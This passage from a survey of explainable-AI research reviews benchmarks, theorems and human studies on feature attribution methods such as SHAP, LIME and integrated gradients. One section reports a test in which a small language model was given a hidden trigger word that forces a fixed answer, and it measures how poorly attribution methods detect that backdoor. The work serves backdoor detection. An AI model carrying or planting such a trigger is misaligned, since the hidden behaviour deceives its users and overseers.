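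*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized a network's last three layers and found that maps from a variant of LRP still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps, but an SSIM of only about 0.5, so only SSIM registered a change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather model, avoids one kind of rank correlation because most of the attributions are close to zero and would inflate the correlation. It also compares the maps from the trained and random networks with the input, which helps show whether a similarity between the maps comes from the input.

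### Models built to have a known answer

*XAI-Units* tests attribution methods on small networks whose weights the researchers set by hand. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, such as a weighted sum, a feature that cancels another, or a logical AND. The table gives the mean squared difference between each method's attributions and the expected ones:

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features | AND |
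|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| LIME, without a penalty | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

Every method passes the linear test. The other columns are harder to interpret, because a model's formula doesn't determine how to divide the effect of an interaction between features. Suppose a feature x has weight 1 when a second feature c is 0 and weight 3 when c is 1. At x = 1 and c = 1, with zeros as the reference, the benchmark's answer is 3 for x and 0 for c, because it removes x first. The exact Shapley values are 2 for x and 1 for c, so they are scored as wrong.

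The test with cancelling features does reveal a fault in integrated gradients. Suppose x adds 1 to the score and c cancels that. The benchmark's expected attributions for x and c are (1, −1). The Shapley values are (0.5, −0.5), and their opposite signs at least show the conflict. Integrated gradients gave zero to both features in the hand-built network, because the cancellation made the gradients vanish. In trained networks, the method's error fell from 0.175 to 0.060, perhaps because the cancellation was spread across many neurons.

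KernelSHAP's large errors most likely came from using too few sets of features, since the sampling method estimates the same Shapley values far more accurately. *XAI-Units* attributes the errors to KernelSHAP's linear surrogate, but that surrogate gives the exact values when it uses every set.

Tests with known answers can also expose faulty software. One network had features that raised the scores of all classes equally and so could not affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these features zero attribution, but the version in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9. The error disappeared when the researchers applied DeepLIFT to the scores before they were converted into probabilities and used the normalisation that DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended.

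### Planted cues in images and text

For images, *XAI-Units* places shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, 94–96% of the attribution for a convolutional network fell on the shape. When certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, the network could use the background as a shortcut, and the shape's share fell to 50–53%. The drop appeared with all three methods tested (integrated gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT).

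For a vision transformer, the share was only about 70% even with balanced backgrounds. The transformer may have used the background, or the methods may have misdescribed what it used. The researchers know which cue they planted but not exactly how a trained model uses it.

The text test trained a small language model to give a fixed one-token answer whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". There were two versions, and both responded to the word every time. One kept its ability to solve school mathematics problems, while the other lost most of it, falling from about 50% correct to 8%. The table shows roughly how much of the positive attribution went to the trigger word:

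| Method | Version that kept its abilities | Version that lost them |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 8% | 100% |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 6% | 67% |
| LIME | 2% | 37% |
| KernelSHAP | 1% | 14% |
| Integrated gradients | −1% | 4% |

The methods rank in the same order for both versions, but the left column is more worrying. Its model behaved normally apart from the trigger, which is closer to what someone searching for a hidden backdoor would face, and even the best method gave the trigger only 8% of the attribution. Part of the rest may be correct if removing other tokens also made the fixed answer less likely, but the benchmark assumes that only the trigger matters.

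### Steering features inside a language model

Attribution methods can also score a model's internal features instead of its inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal vector as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large collection. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Researchers can turn a feature up while the model runs, which is called steering, and observe the effect.

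Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They then computed SHAP values for the probe. Finally, they turned up each of 116 features in GPT-2 and recorded how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The table shows the rank correlations between the scores and the effects of steering:

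| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear probe: weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Small neural network as probe: SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Small neural network as probe: integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another much better on the neural probe (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them agreed with steering. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they have identified what affects the language model's behavior.

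SHAP values are exact for a linear probe, so the low correlations don't show that SHAP misdescribed it. Steering measured the effect on GPT-2, which may use the features differently from the probe, which was about 76% accurate.

The near-zero correlation for direction also has a simpler explanation. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in those sentences and its mean in 100 reference sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the size and sign of the difference are mostly due to chance. If a feature has weight 2 and a mean of 0.49 in the 2,000 sentences and 0.50 in the reference sentences, its average SHAP value is −0.02, even though increasing the feature raises the probe's score, as its positive weight correctly indicates.

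SHAP values for single sentences avoid this averaging. When Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off active features one sentence at a time, these values correlated weakly with the signed effects for the linear probe (0.144), but still better than the averaged values did (−0.311).

They also edited sentences so that the source of the sentiment was known. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, it did so only 52% of the time, hardly better than chance, although GPT-2's preference moved in the right direction in 77% of the pairs. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. These results come from one layer of one small model on one task.

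### Stability is not faithfulness

An explanation is stable if it stays nearly the same when the input changes slightly and the prediction doesn't. A common measure, sensitivity, is the largest change in the attribution φ that a small disturbance e can cause:

sensitivity = max ‖φ(x + e) − φ(x)‖, for all e up to a chosen size.

A lower score is better, but a method that highlights the centre of every image scores 0 without using the model, because its explanation never changes. An accurate explanation can also score badly. When x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, a small change can switch which input is smaller, and the correct gradient of min(x₁, x₂) then jumps.

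Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested four attribution methods on about 70,000 images and four networks. They rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed, or added noise to the images and compared the attributions before and after. They discarded pairs in which the predicted class changed, because the explanation should then change too. Their score averages structural similarity (SSIM), rank correlation, and the overlap between the two attributions' 100 most important values.

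Without this filter, up to 99% of the pairs in some conditions would have compared explanations of different predictions. That figure says little about networks in normal use. It comes mainly from shifting, brightening and compressing images in two collections for which the researchers had not retrained the networks. On ImageNet, which the networks did know, about 63% of predictions stayed the same. (The averages by dataset and by type of change are incompatible, so the exact shares are uncertain.)

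Grad-CAM was the most stable method on every dataset and network. On ImageNet it scored 0.72, compared with 0.46 for integrated gradients, 0.43 for GradientSHAP (a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values) and 0.33 for LIME. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse grid, often only 7 × 7 cells, absorbs small changes. The coarse grid also helps when the image rotates, because the benchmark compares maps at the same pixel positions. A map that correctly follows the rotated object therefore loses points, and a detailed map loses more than a blurred one.

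### Which results recur?

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on ImageNet and ten collections of medical images. They used three networks: ResNet-50, which is convolutional, ViT-Base, a transformer, and CLIP, whose training matched images with captions. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives the scores on ImageNet. Each cell below shows the insertion score, where higher is better, and then the sensitivity, where lower is better:

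| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.56 / 0.77 | 0.41 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 / 0.35 | 0.40 / 0.26 | 0.30 / 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 0.50 / 0.20 | 0.49 / 0.15 | 0.40 / 0.20 |
| Occlusion | 0.25 / 0.00 | 0.35 / 0.47 | 0.29 / 0.49 |

Grad-CAM and the averaged integrated gradients did well on insertion with all three networks, and SmoothGrad was always the least stable. Occlusion's stability depended on the network. On ResNet-50 it was perfectly stable but had one of the lowest insertion scores. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the perfect stability to occlusion's fixed sliding window, but the window was also fixed on the other two networks.

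These patterns did not hold for medical images. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the lowest insertion score of all 11 methods on blood cell images. On retinal scans, SmoothGrad was among the most stable methods and Grad-CAM was the least stable.

The study's overall rankings are less reliable than its individual scores. The rankings put SmoothGrad first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. But two of the six measures have identical values throughout, so the rankings count the same result twice, and the average ranks in the main text differ from those in the supplement. ResNet-50 also assigned nearly every image in two medical datasets to the same class, so the attribution methods had little to explain there.

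The methods rank differently again on tabular data. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and single-feature removal on 32 datasets, grouping the models by predictive performance. The group averages for sensitivity ranged from 0.12 to 0.45 for LIME and from 0.89 to 1.46 for KernelSHAP, so LIME was much more stable, although it had come last in the image benchmark. KernelSHAP used only 200 samples per explanation, and the datasets averaged 93 features, so some of its instability is probably sampling error.

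LIME was also less faithful than KernelSHAP in most groups, and in some groups its attributions had almost no correlation with the effects of changing the features. Pereira and colleagues suspect that an unsuitable kernel width was the cause. Stability also did not indicate whether a prediction was right, since LIME's average sensitivity was about the same for cases that every model classified correctly as for cases that every model got wrong.

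Stability and faithfulness therefore don't match in either images or tables, but the methods rank differently in the two. Even Grad-CAM's first place for stability depends on the measure. Both image benchmarks used ResNet-50 and ImageNet, where Grad-CAM was the most stable of four methods by the combined score but the second least stable of 11 by sensitivity.

Single-feature removal came first in the trigger-word test, and on tabular data its average correlation with the effects of changing features was between 0.79 and 0.99. Pereira and colleagues point out that the tabular measure follows nearly the same procedure as the method itself. When they instead removed features cumulatively, in order of importance, the three methods scored almost the same.

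## Why do methods disagree, and what does theory say they can show?

The methods in the earlier sections give many different explanations of a single prediction. In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2·x₂ + 3·x₁·x₂², the score rises from 0 at the reference input (0, 0) to 6 at the input (1, 1). Alone, x₁ adds 1 and x₂ adds 2, and every method in the table attributes these amounts to them. The methods differ only in how they treat the remaining 3, which comes from the interaction between x₁ and x₂.

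| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Treatment of the interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 | Halves it, by averaging over both orders |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 4 | 6 | Splits it 1 to 2, because the diagonal path detects the square |
| Guided integrated gradients | 1 | 5 | 6 | Gives it all to x₂, because the path changes x₁ first |
| Occlusion | 4 | 5 | 9 | Counts it twice, because removing either feature removes it |
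| LIME, weights 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | Adds 2 to each coefficient, an amount that depends on the kernel width |
| Gradient times input | 4 | 8 | 12 | Counts it three times, because the slopes are steepest at (1, 1) |

Each difference comes from one of the choices that Sarpong and Commey list. The two versions of integrated gradients differ only in their path, while occlusion and LIME use different altered inputs. A different reference input would change every row.

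All six methods rank x₂ first, but a small change to the model can make them disagree. If x₁ alone added 2.5 instead of 1, the Shapley values would be (4, 3.5) and the integrated gradients (3.5, 4). The two methods would then rank the features differently, even though both are complete and use the same reference input.

### How much do methods disagree in practice?

Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by asking data scientists what they would count as a disagreement. The data scientists mostly cared about whether two methods pick the same top features, put them in the same order and give them the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures such as

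feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

rank agreement = (number of features at the same position in both lists) / k.

In the altered example with k = 2, Shapley values and integrated gradients have a feature agreement of 1 and a rank agreement of 0.

The study compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on news articles, photographs and two tables of data. One table, COMPAS, contains seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predicted whether a defendant's risk score for reoffending was high or low. When the model was a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants.

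Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Gradients and SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivity, agreed closely with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, which measure contribution. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

On news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, although matching exact positions in a long list is a strict test. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, probably because both scored the same patches by hiding them. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

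Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting COMPAS explanations to 25 people who work on or with machine learning. When KernelSHAP was one of the two methods, participants chose it about two thirds of the time, but the study provides no evidence that it was right more often. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, 86% either resolved them with personal rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them.

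*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* finds that faithfulness tests also disagree, so they offer no easy way to choose between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare users some confusion, but the steering experiment on GPT-2 showed that agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right.

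### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Even when computed exactly, a complete method may not show whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the model's score. Suppose a model has one input t and returns f(t) = 4t(1 − t). With 0 as the reference input and 1 as the actual input, the score is 0 at both, so completeness requires an attribution of 0. But the slope at t = 1 is −4, so a slight increase in t would lower the score. The model −4t(1 − t) also gets an attribution of 0, although its slope at t = 1 is +4, and so does a model that ignores t.

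Conversely, models that behave identically near the input can get any attribution. Adding c·max(0, 1 − 2t) to f leaves f unchanged for t above 1/2, but it raises the score at the reference input to c, so the attribution becomes −c.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this into a general theorem. A user sees the attributions for an input and has to decide between two hypotheses about how the score responds when one feature moves by up to δ. For example, the score may rise with the feature or fall. Let specificity be the probability of a correct decision when the first hypothesis holds, and sensitivity the same probability for the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

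specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the attributions guarantee nothing better than guessing. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **The method is complete and linear.** Here "linear" means that if a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.
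- **The reference input lies partly outside the range being asked about.** If the reference is the training data, one example outside that range is enough.
- **The class of possible models is rich.** It must include models that behave as either hypothesis describes within the range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks can do this.

Like the example, the proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the model elsewhere until the feature's attribution reaches a chosen value. Doing this for both hypotheses produces two models with the same attributions but opposite behaviour near the input, so no rule based on the attributions can distinguish them.

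This is a worst-case result, and a trained network may be less awkward than the models in the proof. But simple models can fail often too. Take the models f(t) = at² − t at t = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and a reference distribution whose mean is 0 and mean square 0.6. The attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ whenever a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time. For models of this type, Bilodeau and colleagues put the share between a quarter and a half. (Their statement leaves out the condition that the reference distribution has mean zero, without which the share can be much smaller.)

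They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. For 20 inputs per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then checked how well the feature's attribution predicted which direction of change would raise the score and whether the score was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images, where each feature was a single pixel.

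The test of direction was stricter than necessary because it used only the attribution. Even in a linear model that adds €2,000 per square metre, a smaller-than-average apartment gets a negative attribution for its area. A user who knows the apartment's area and the average can divide the attribution by the difference to recover the correct slope, but the test did not allow for this. These negative attributions may explain why integrated gradients usually did better with each feature's minimum as the reference, since no feature can then fall below its reference value. The theorem still holds, because it covers every possible way of using the attributions.

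People do make inferences from attributions of the kind the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying cancer trials who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

Their remedy is to ask the model directly. To find out whether the score depends on a feature near the input, one can try random values of that feature and see whether the score changes. If the model ignores the feature, this test never gives a false alarm. If the score can change by at most L per unit, a change of size ε can't be an arbitrarily narrow spike, so enough queries will find it. For n queries within a distance δ, they give the sensitivity as

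1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and testing ten together takes about 20,000. For small enough changes, the answer can be read directly from a gradient.

### When does an explanation narrow down the possible models?

Bilodeau and colleagues consider particular questions about a model, while Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation provides any reliable information beyond the prediction. They represent everything the user already knows about the model as a class of possible functions. The prediction rules out the functions that would give a different score for this input, and the explanation may rule out more. In their November 2026 revision, an explanation counts as informative if it also limits what the model could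 predict on a random sample of other inputs. This is a weak requirement, because ruling out a few outputs in a tiny region is enough.

Four common kinds of explanation fail to meet it when the class of models is unrestricted:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the user knows the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with limited slopes | A function whose slopes are limited and change gradually |
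| SHAP (interventional) | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |

In the proof for gradients, changing the function only in a tiny neighbourhood of the input can produce any gradient there without affecting the predictions on the sample.

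Apart from the model's average output, SHAP values depend only on the model's outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained, though these inputs can be far from it. If an apartment has an area of exactly 50.137 m², a random sample of other apartments will almost certainly not include one with the same area. A deep tree can therefore give the sampled apartments any predictions without changing the first apartment's SHAP values. This argument requires continuous features, so it doesn't cover tables with yes-or-no answers or whole numbers, where many rows share values.

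Shallow trees lack this freedom. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, and one must contain the input. The other seven can fit seven other points with different scores. A counterfactual takes up one of those seven leaves, so only six remain, and some combinations of predictions become impossible.

An anchor with precision 1 and a counterfactual known to be the nearest remain informative even without a limit on the tree's depth, because each establishes the outcome throughout a region.

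Günther and colleagues prove that these uninformative explanations remain uninformative when any finite number of them are combined, as long as the anchors do not overlap. The result covers the common practice of averaging SHAP values over many cases to understand the whole model.

If two features are always equal, SHAP can provably be uninformative even for simple functions that are constant on each cell of a grid. This is because interventional SHAP values depend on the model's output for inputs that never occur.

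The theorems apply only to what a user can rule out with certainty. In practice, a user may reasonably believe that a trained model is unlikely to change wildly between neighbouring inputs, but Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the theorems to future work. They accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

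The results also suggest improving an explanation by publishing a guarantee about the model with it. Suppose a bank reports that a counterfactual application scores 0.2 above the cut-off and guarantees that the score never changes by more than 2 per unit of distance. Every application within 0.1 of the counterfactual would then also be approved.

### One ranking for many equally good models

If two features are always equal, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ make the same predictions on real data, but one uses only the first feature and the other only the second. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no single ranking can do justice to both. They consider rankings of global importance, such as each feature's average absolute SHAP value, and define three properties:

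- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature j more importance than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce. (Stability under small changes to the input is a different property.)
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, without ties. (This has nothing to do with attributions that add up to the right total.)

The theorem assumes that training can produce one model in which feature j is more important than feature k and another in which k is more important. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say j above k. Stability requires the same order for both models, so j also ranks above k for the model in which k is more important, which contradicts faithfulness. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies every logical step.

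The result is certain, but it follows almost directly from the definitions, which require the same ranking for models whose own rankings differ. Its practical importance depends on how often training produces such models. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues retrained models with different random seeds and found unstable rankings in 68% of the datasets.

The paper's quantitative results depend on several assumptions about real models, which Lean can't verify. One concerns gradient boosting, which trains a series of trees that each correct the errors of those before. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the theory predicts that the favoured feature will appear in 5.3 times as many splits as the other, but the measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The measurements also need some caution, because at the same correlation, and with true effects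 that differ by 0.2, the paper reports that rankings flipped 48% of the time in one table and 0% in another.

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, averaging their feature importances and reporting ties between features that can't be separated. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the share of flipped rankings from 18.7% to 3.7%. The averaged ranking describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which suits a scientist studying the data. Someone who wants to know about the one model in use can instead rank the features for that model alone and accept a less stable ranking.

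### Attributing to groups of features

Some of the disagreement disappears if the explanation can assign credit to groups of features. In the running example, suppose x₁ gets credit a and x₂ gets credit b. Ideally, a would equal the score with x₁ alone (1), b would equal the score with x₂ alone (2), and a + b would equal the score with both (6). But the errors |1 − a|, |2 − b| and |6 − a − b| always add up to at least 3. Shapley values and integrated gradients both reach this minimum. The Shapley–Taylor index removes the error by adding a separate number for the pair.

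*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves this more generally. For a sum of two products that share some features, attributions to single features have an unavoidable total error. For any polynomial with m terms, m suitable groups of features are enough to reduce the error to zero. In the paper's calculations, the minimum error for single features grew exponentially with the number of features. But the total covers every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so we can infer little about the typical error from this growth.

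For a real network, nobody knows the right groups in advance. You et al. therefore train an extra component to choose up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the image patches or words. The original network scores each group separately, and the final prediction is a weighted sum of these scores. The groups' contributions are exact because the model computes its prediction from them. However, how the network scores a single group remains opaque, and each group's weight also depends on the other groups.

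Grouping features solves the problem of dividing interactions but not the problem of local behaviour. The model 4t(1 − t), for example, has only one feature, so there is nothing to group. Bilodeau and colleagues also extend their theorem to groups of features.

### Choosing the question first

Bilodeau et al. and Krishna et al. both advise users to define their goal before choosing a method. In the running example, the gradient gives the rate at which the score would rise if x₂ increased slightly, and occlusion gives the amount the score would drop if x₂ returned to 0. Users can check both values against the model, but they can't check a claim about how much of the 6 is due to x₂, because that depends on how they divide the interaction.

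A precise question may still be expensive to answer, but it makes it possible to tell whether a method has answered it correctly.

### Would a simpler model be better?

A more radical response is to stop explaining opaque models and use models that are interpretable by design. Günther and colleagues report that in 2019 Cynthia Rudin called for an end to post-hoc explanations because they can be "misleading and often wrong". The argument is strongest for high-stakes decisions. A simple explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace the model; otherwise, people who rely on the explanation will sometimes be wrong.

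The usual answer is that complex models predict better, so giving them up has a cost. How large that cost is depends on the data. Krishna and colleagues report these accuracies for the models in their study:

| Model | COMPAS | German credit applications |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75% | 65% |
| Neural network | 73% | 64% |
| Random forest | 79% | 73% |

A bank or court would have gained nothing by replacing the logistic regression with the neural network, but the random forest was 4 to 8 percentage points better. For photographs, the loss of accuracy can be much larger. In the experiments by You and colleagues, restricting a network's input from the whole image to the 20% that LIME ranked highest raised its error rate from 9.7% to 32.7%.

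The theorems by Günther and colleagues partly support Rudin, since they imply that post-hoc explanations are useful only if the model is simple in some way. But the model doesn't have to be simple enough for a person to read. A network with millions of weights is opaque, but if its slopes have a guaranteed limit, its counterfactuals are informative when their scores are also reported.

The problem of equally good models also affects interpretable models. The Lasso tends to keep only one feature from a correlated group, and Caraker and colleagues note that it can be any of them. A reader who fully understands the resulting formula can still wrongly conclude that the dropped features are irrelevant to the outcome.

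## Do explanations help people make better decisions with a model's advice?

Doctors, loan officers and factory inspectors often make the final decision after seeing a model's prediction. An explanation is supposed to help them notice when the prediction is wrong. Even a faithful explanation may fail, because people can ignore it, misread it or let it convince them that a wrong prediction is right. Researchers therefore run experiments to compare how often people make the same kind of decision correctly with and without explanations.

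### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured these behaviours. In 20 of them, participants first decided alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Comparing the two answers gives two measures:

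relative AI reliance = share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong and the model right

relative self-reliance = share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where the person was right and the model wrong.

Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 20 patients whom the model diagnoses correctly, and she switches to the model's diagnosis for 12 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 60%. If the model is wrong about 10 patients whom she had diagnosed correctly, and she keeps her diagnosis for 4 of them, her relative self-reliance is 40%. An explanation that only makes the model more persuasive will raise the first number and lower the second, but one that helps her tell good advice from bad can raise one without lowering the other.

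Most of the simpler measures don't capture this difference. Trust is an attitude, and people can trust a system that is often wrong or rely on one they distrust. Satisfaction has the same weakness. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps as understandable and trustworthy. Such ratings don't show whether the heatmaps would lead to better diagnoses. The rate of agreement with the model is an even worse measure, because it counts following wrong advice as a success.

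Accuracy measures how good people's decisions are, but not how they reached them. If a person is right 60% of the time and the model 90%, anything that makes the person follow the model more often will usually raise accuracy, even a false claim that the model never fails. The person could reach 90% by always following the model, without looking at the cases. Many researchers therefore look for complementary performance, where the person and the model together do better than either alone.

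### What an explanation can add

A feature attribution can be computed entirely from the model, the input and the prediction. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an ideal reasoner would decide equally well with or without the explanation. An ideal reasoner is someone who has the input and the prediction, knows how they relate to the outcome and draws every correct conclusion from them. If they have all the model's inputs, they don't need the prediction either.

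An explanation can help because people don't use all the information in front of them. It may direct a doctor's attention to a part of an X-ray that she would have overlooked. It may also help her judge whether the prediction is right, by letting her compare the explanation with what she knows. This comparison requires some knowledge of the subject.

Guo and colleagues define three values of an explanation and illustrate them with a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and not ordering one always scores 0.5. Ordering is therefore better when the probability of disease is above 50%. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease.

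- **Theoretical value:** the most that anyone could gain from the information about individual patients. Without that information, the best policy is to order no biopsies, which scores 0.5. If the X-rays divide the patients into two equal groups with risks of 70% and 10%, an ideal reasoner would order biopsies only for the first group. The average score would be (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6, so the theoretical value is 0.1.
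- **Human-complementary value:** the part of this gain that the doctor's decisions without the explanation have not already captured. Suppose she orders biopsies for half of the patients, and 60% of them have the disease, compared with 20% of the rest. Her average score is (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55, which leaves 0.05.
- **Behavioural value:** the change in her average score when she actually receives the explanation, measured in a randomised experiment. If her score rises from 0.55 to 0.57, the behavioural value is 0.02.

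The theoretical value depends only on the task, so researchers can determine it before recruiting participants. If it is close to zero, no explanation can help much.

With real chest X-rays and hospital records, Guo and colleagues estimated a theoretical value of about 0.12, a quarter of the score without information. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the doctors' decisions had captured almost none of the available gain. But Guo and colleagues inferred the biopsy decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' reports, and inferred the disease from blood tests for heart problems, so the figures illustrate the method more than they measure doctors. On their own, LIME and SHAP explanations revealed less about the disease than similar past cases did, and all of these explanations revealed much less than the full patient data.

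### Random highlights helped too

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. Online workers read hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or fake. They were right about 51% of the time on their own, hardly better than guessing, while the model was right 87% of the time. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy to about 62%, and being told the model's accuracy as well raised it to about 75%. The reanalysis estimated how much each kind of explanation added to seeing the model's answer alone:

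| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of the ten most heavily weighted words | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Heatmap of random words | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

Guo and colleagues call the first kind LIME heatmaps, but according to their appendix and the original study, these heatmaps showed a linear model's weights. They therefore correctly identified the words with the largest weights, so unfaithfulness can't explain why they did little better than random heatmaps. The two intervals overlap so much that the real heatmaps may have had no advantage.

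The random heatmaps gave no information about the model's reasons, yet they produced most of the gain. The likely explanation is that any highlighting makes a model look more credible, so people follow it more often. With such an accurate model, this is enough to raise accuracy. If people follow the advice in a share q of cases, regardless of whether it is right, their accuracy is

0.87q + 0.13(1 − q).

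If people followed the model's advice 76% of the time instead of 66%, their accuracy would rise from 62% to 69%, which matches the gain from random heatmaps. This calculation assumes that people follow correct and wrong advice equally often, but Lai and Tan found that they followed correct advice somewhat more often. Highlights might also have made people read more carefully. But a plain statement of the model's accuracy had about the same effect as the explanations, which suggests that the model's credibility mattered more than careful reading.

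The random heatmap is like a placebo in a drug trial. Without one, an experiment can show that people make better decisions when they see an explanation, but not that the explanation's content caused the improvement.

### When the model is no better than the person

In most earlier studies, the model was much more accurate than the participants, and explanations raised people's accuracy toward the model's but not above it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) instead selected questions on which the model was about as accurate as an average person, so that people would gain nothing by blindly following it. They recruited 1,626 people to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw highlighted words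 or, for the logic questions, a written argument.

People and the model together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but explanations added no significant benefit over showing the model's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. In a pilot study, highlighting the words that supported each of the two possible answers reduced over-reliance on the model, but people were less accurate overall than when they saw only the words supporting the model's answer.

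When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the two review tasks, the behavioural value of the explanations ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. Most readers can tell whether a review is positive without help, and Guo and colleagues argue that the result was predictable because the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer that people's own decisions lacked.

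That argument explains why the highlights didn't make people better judges of the reviews, but the same measure wouldn't have predicted the effect of the random heatmaps. An explanation with no useful information can still change how often people follow the model. Whether this helps or harms them depends on whether the model is more accurate than they are. Guo and colleagues also made their prediction after the results were known, so it still needs testing in a new experiment.

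### What larger collections of experiments show

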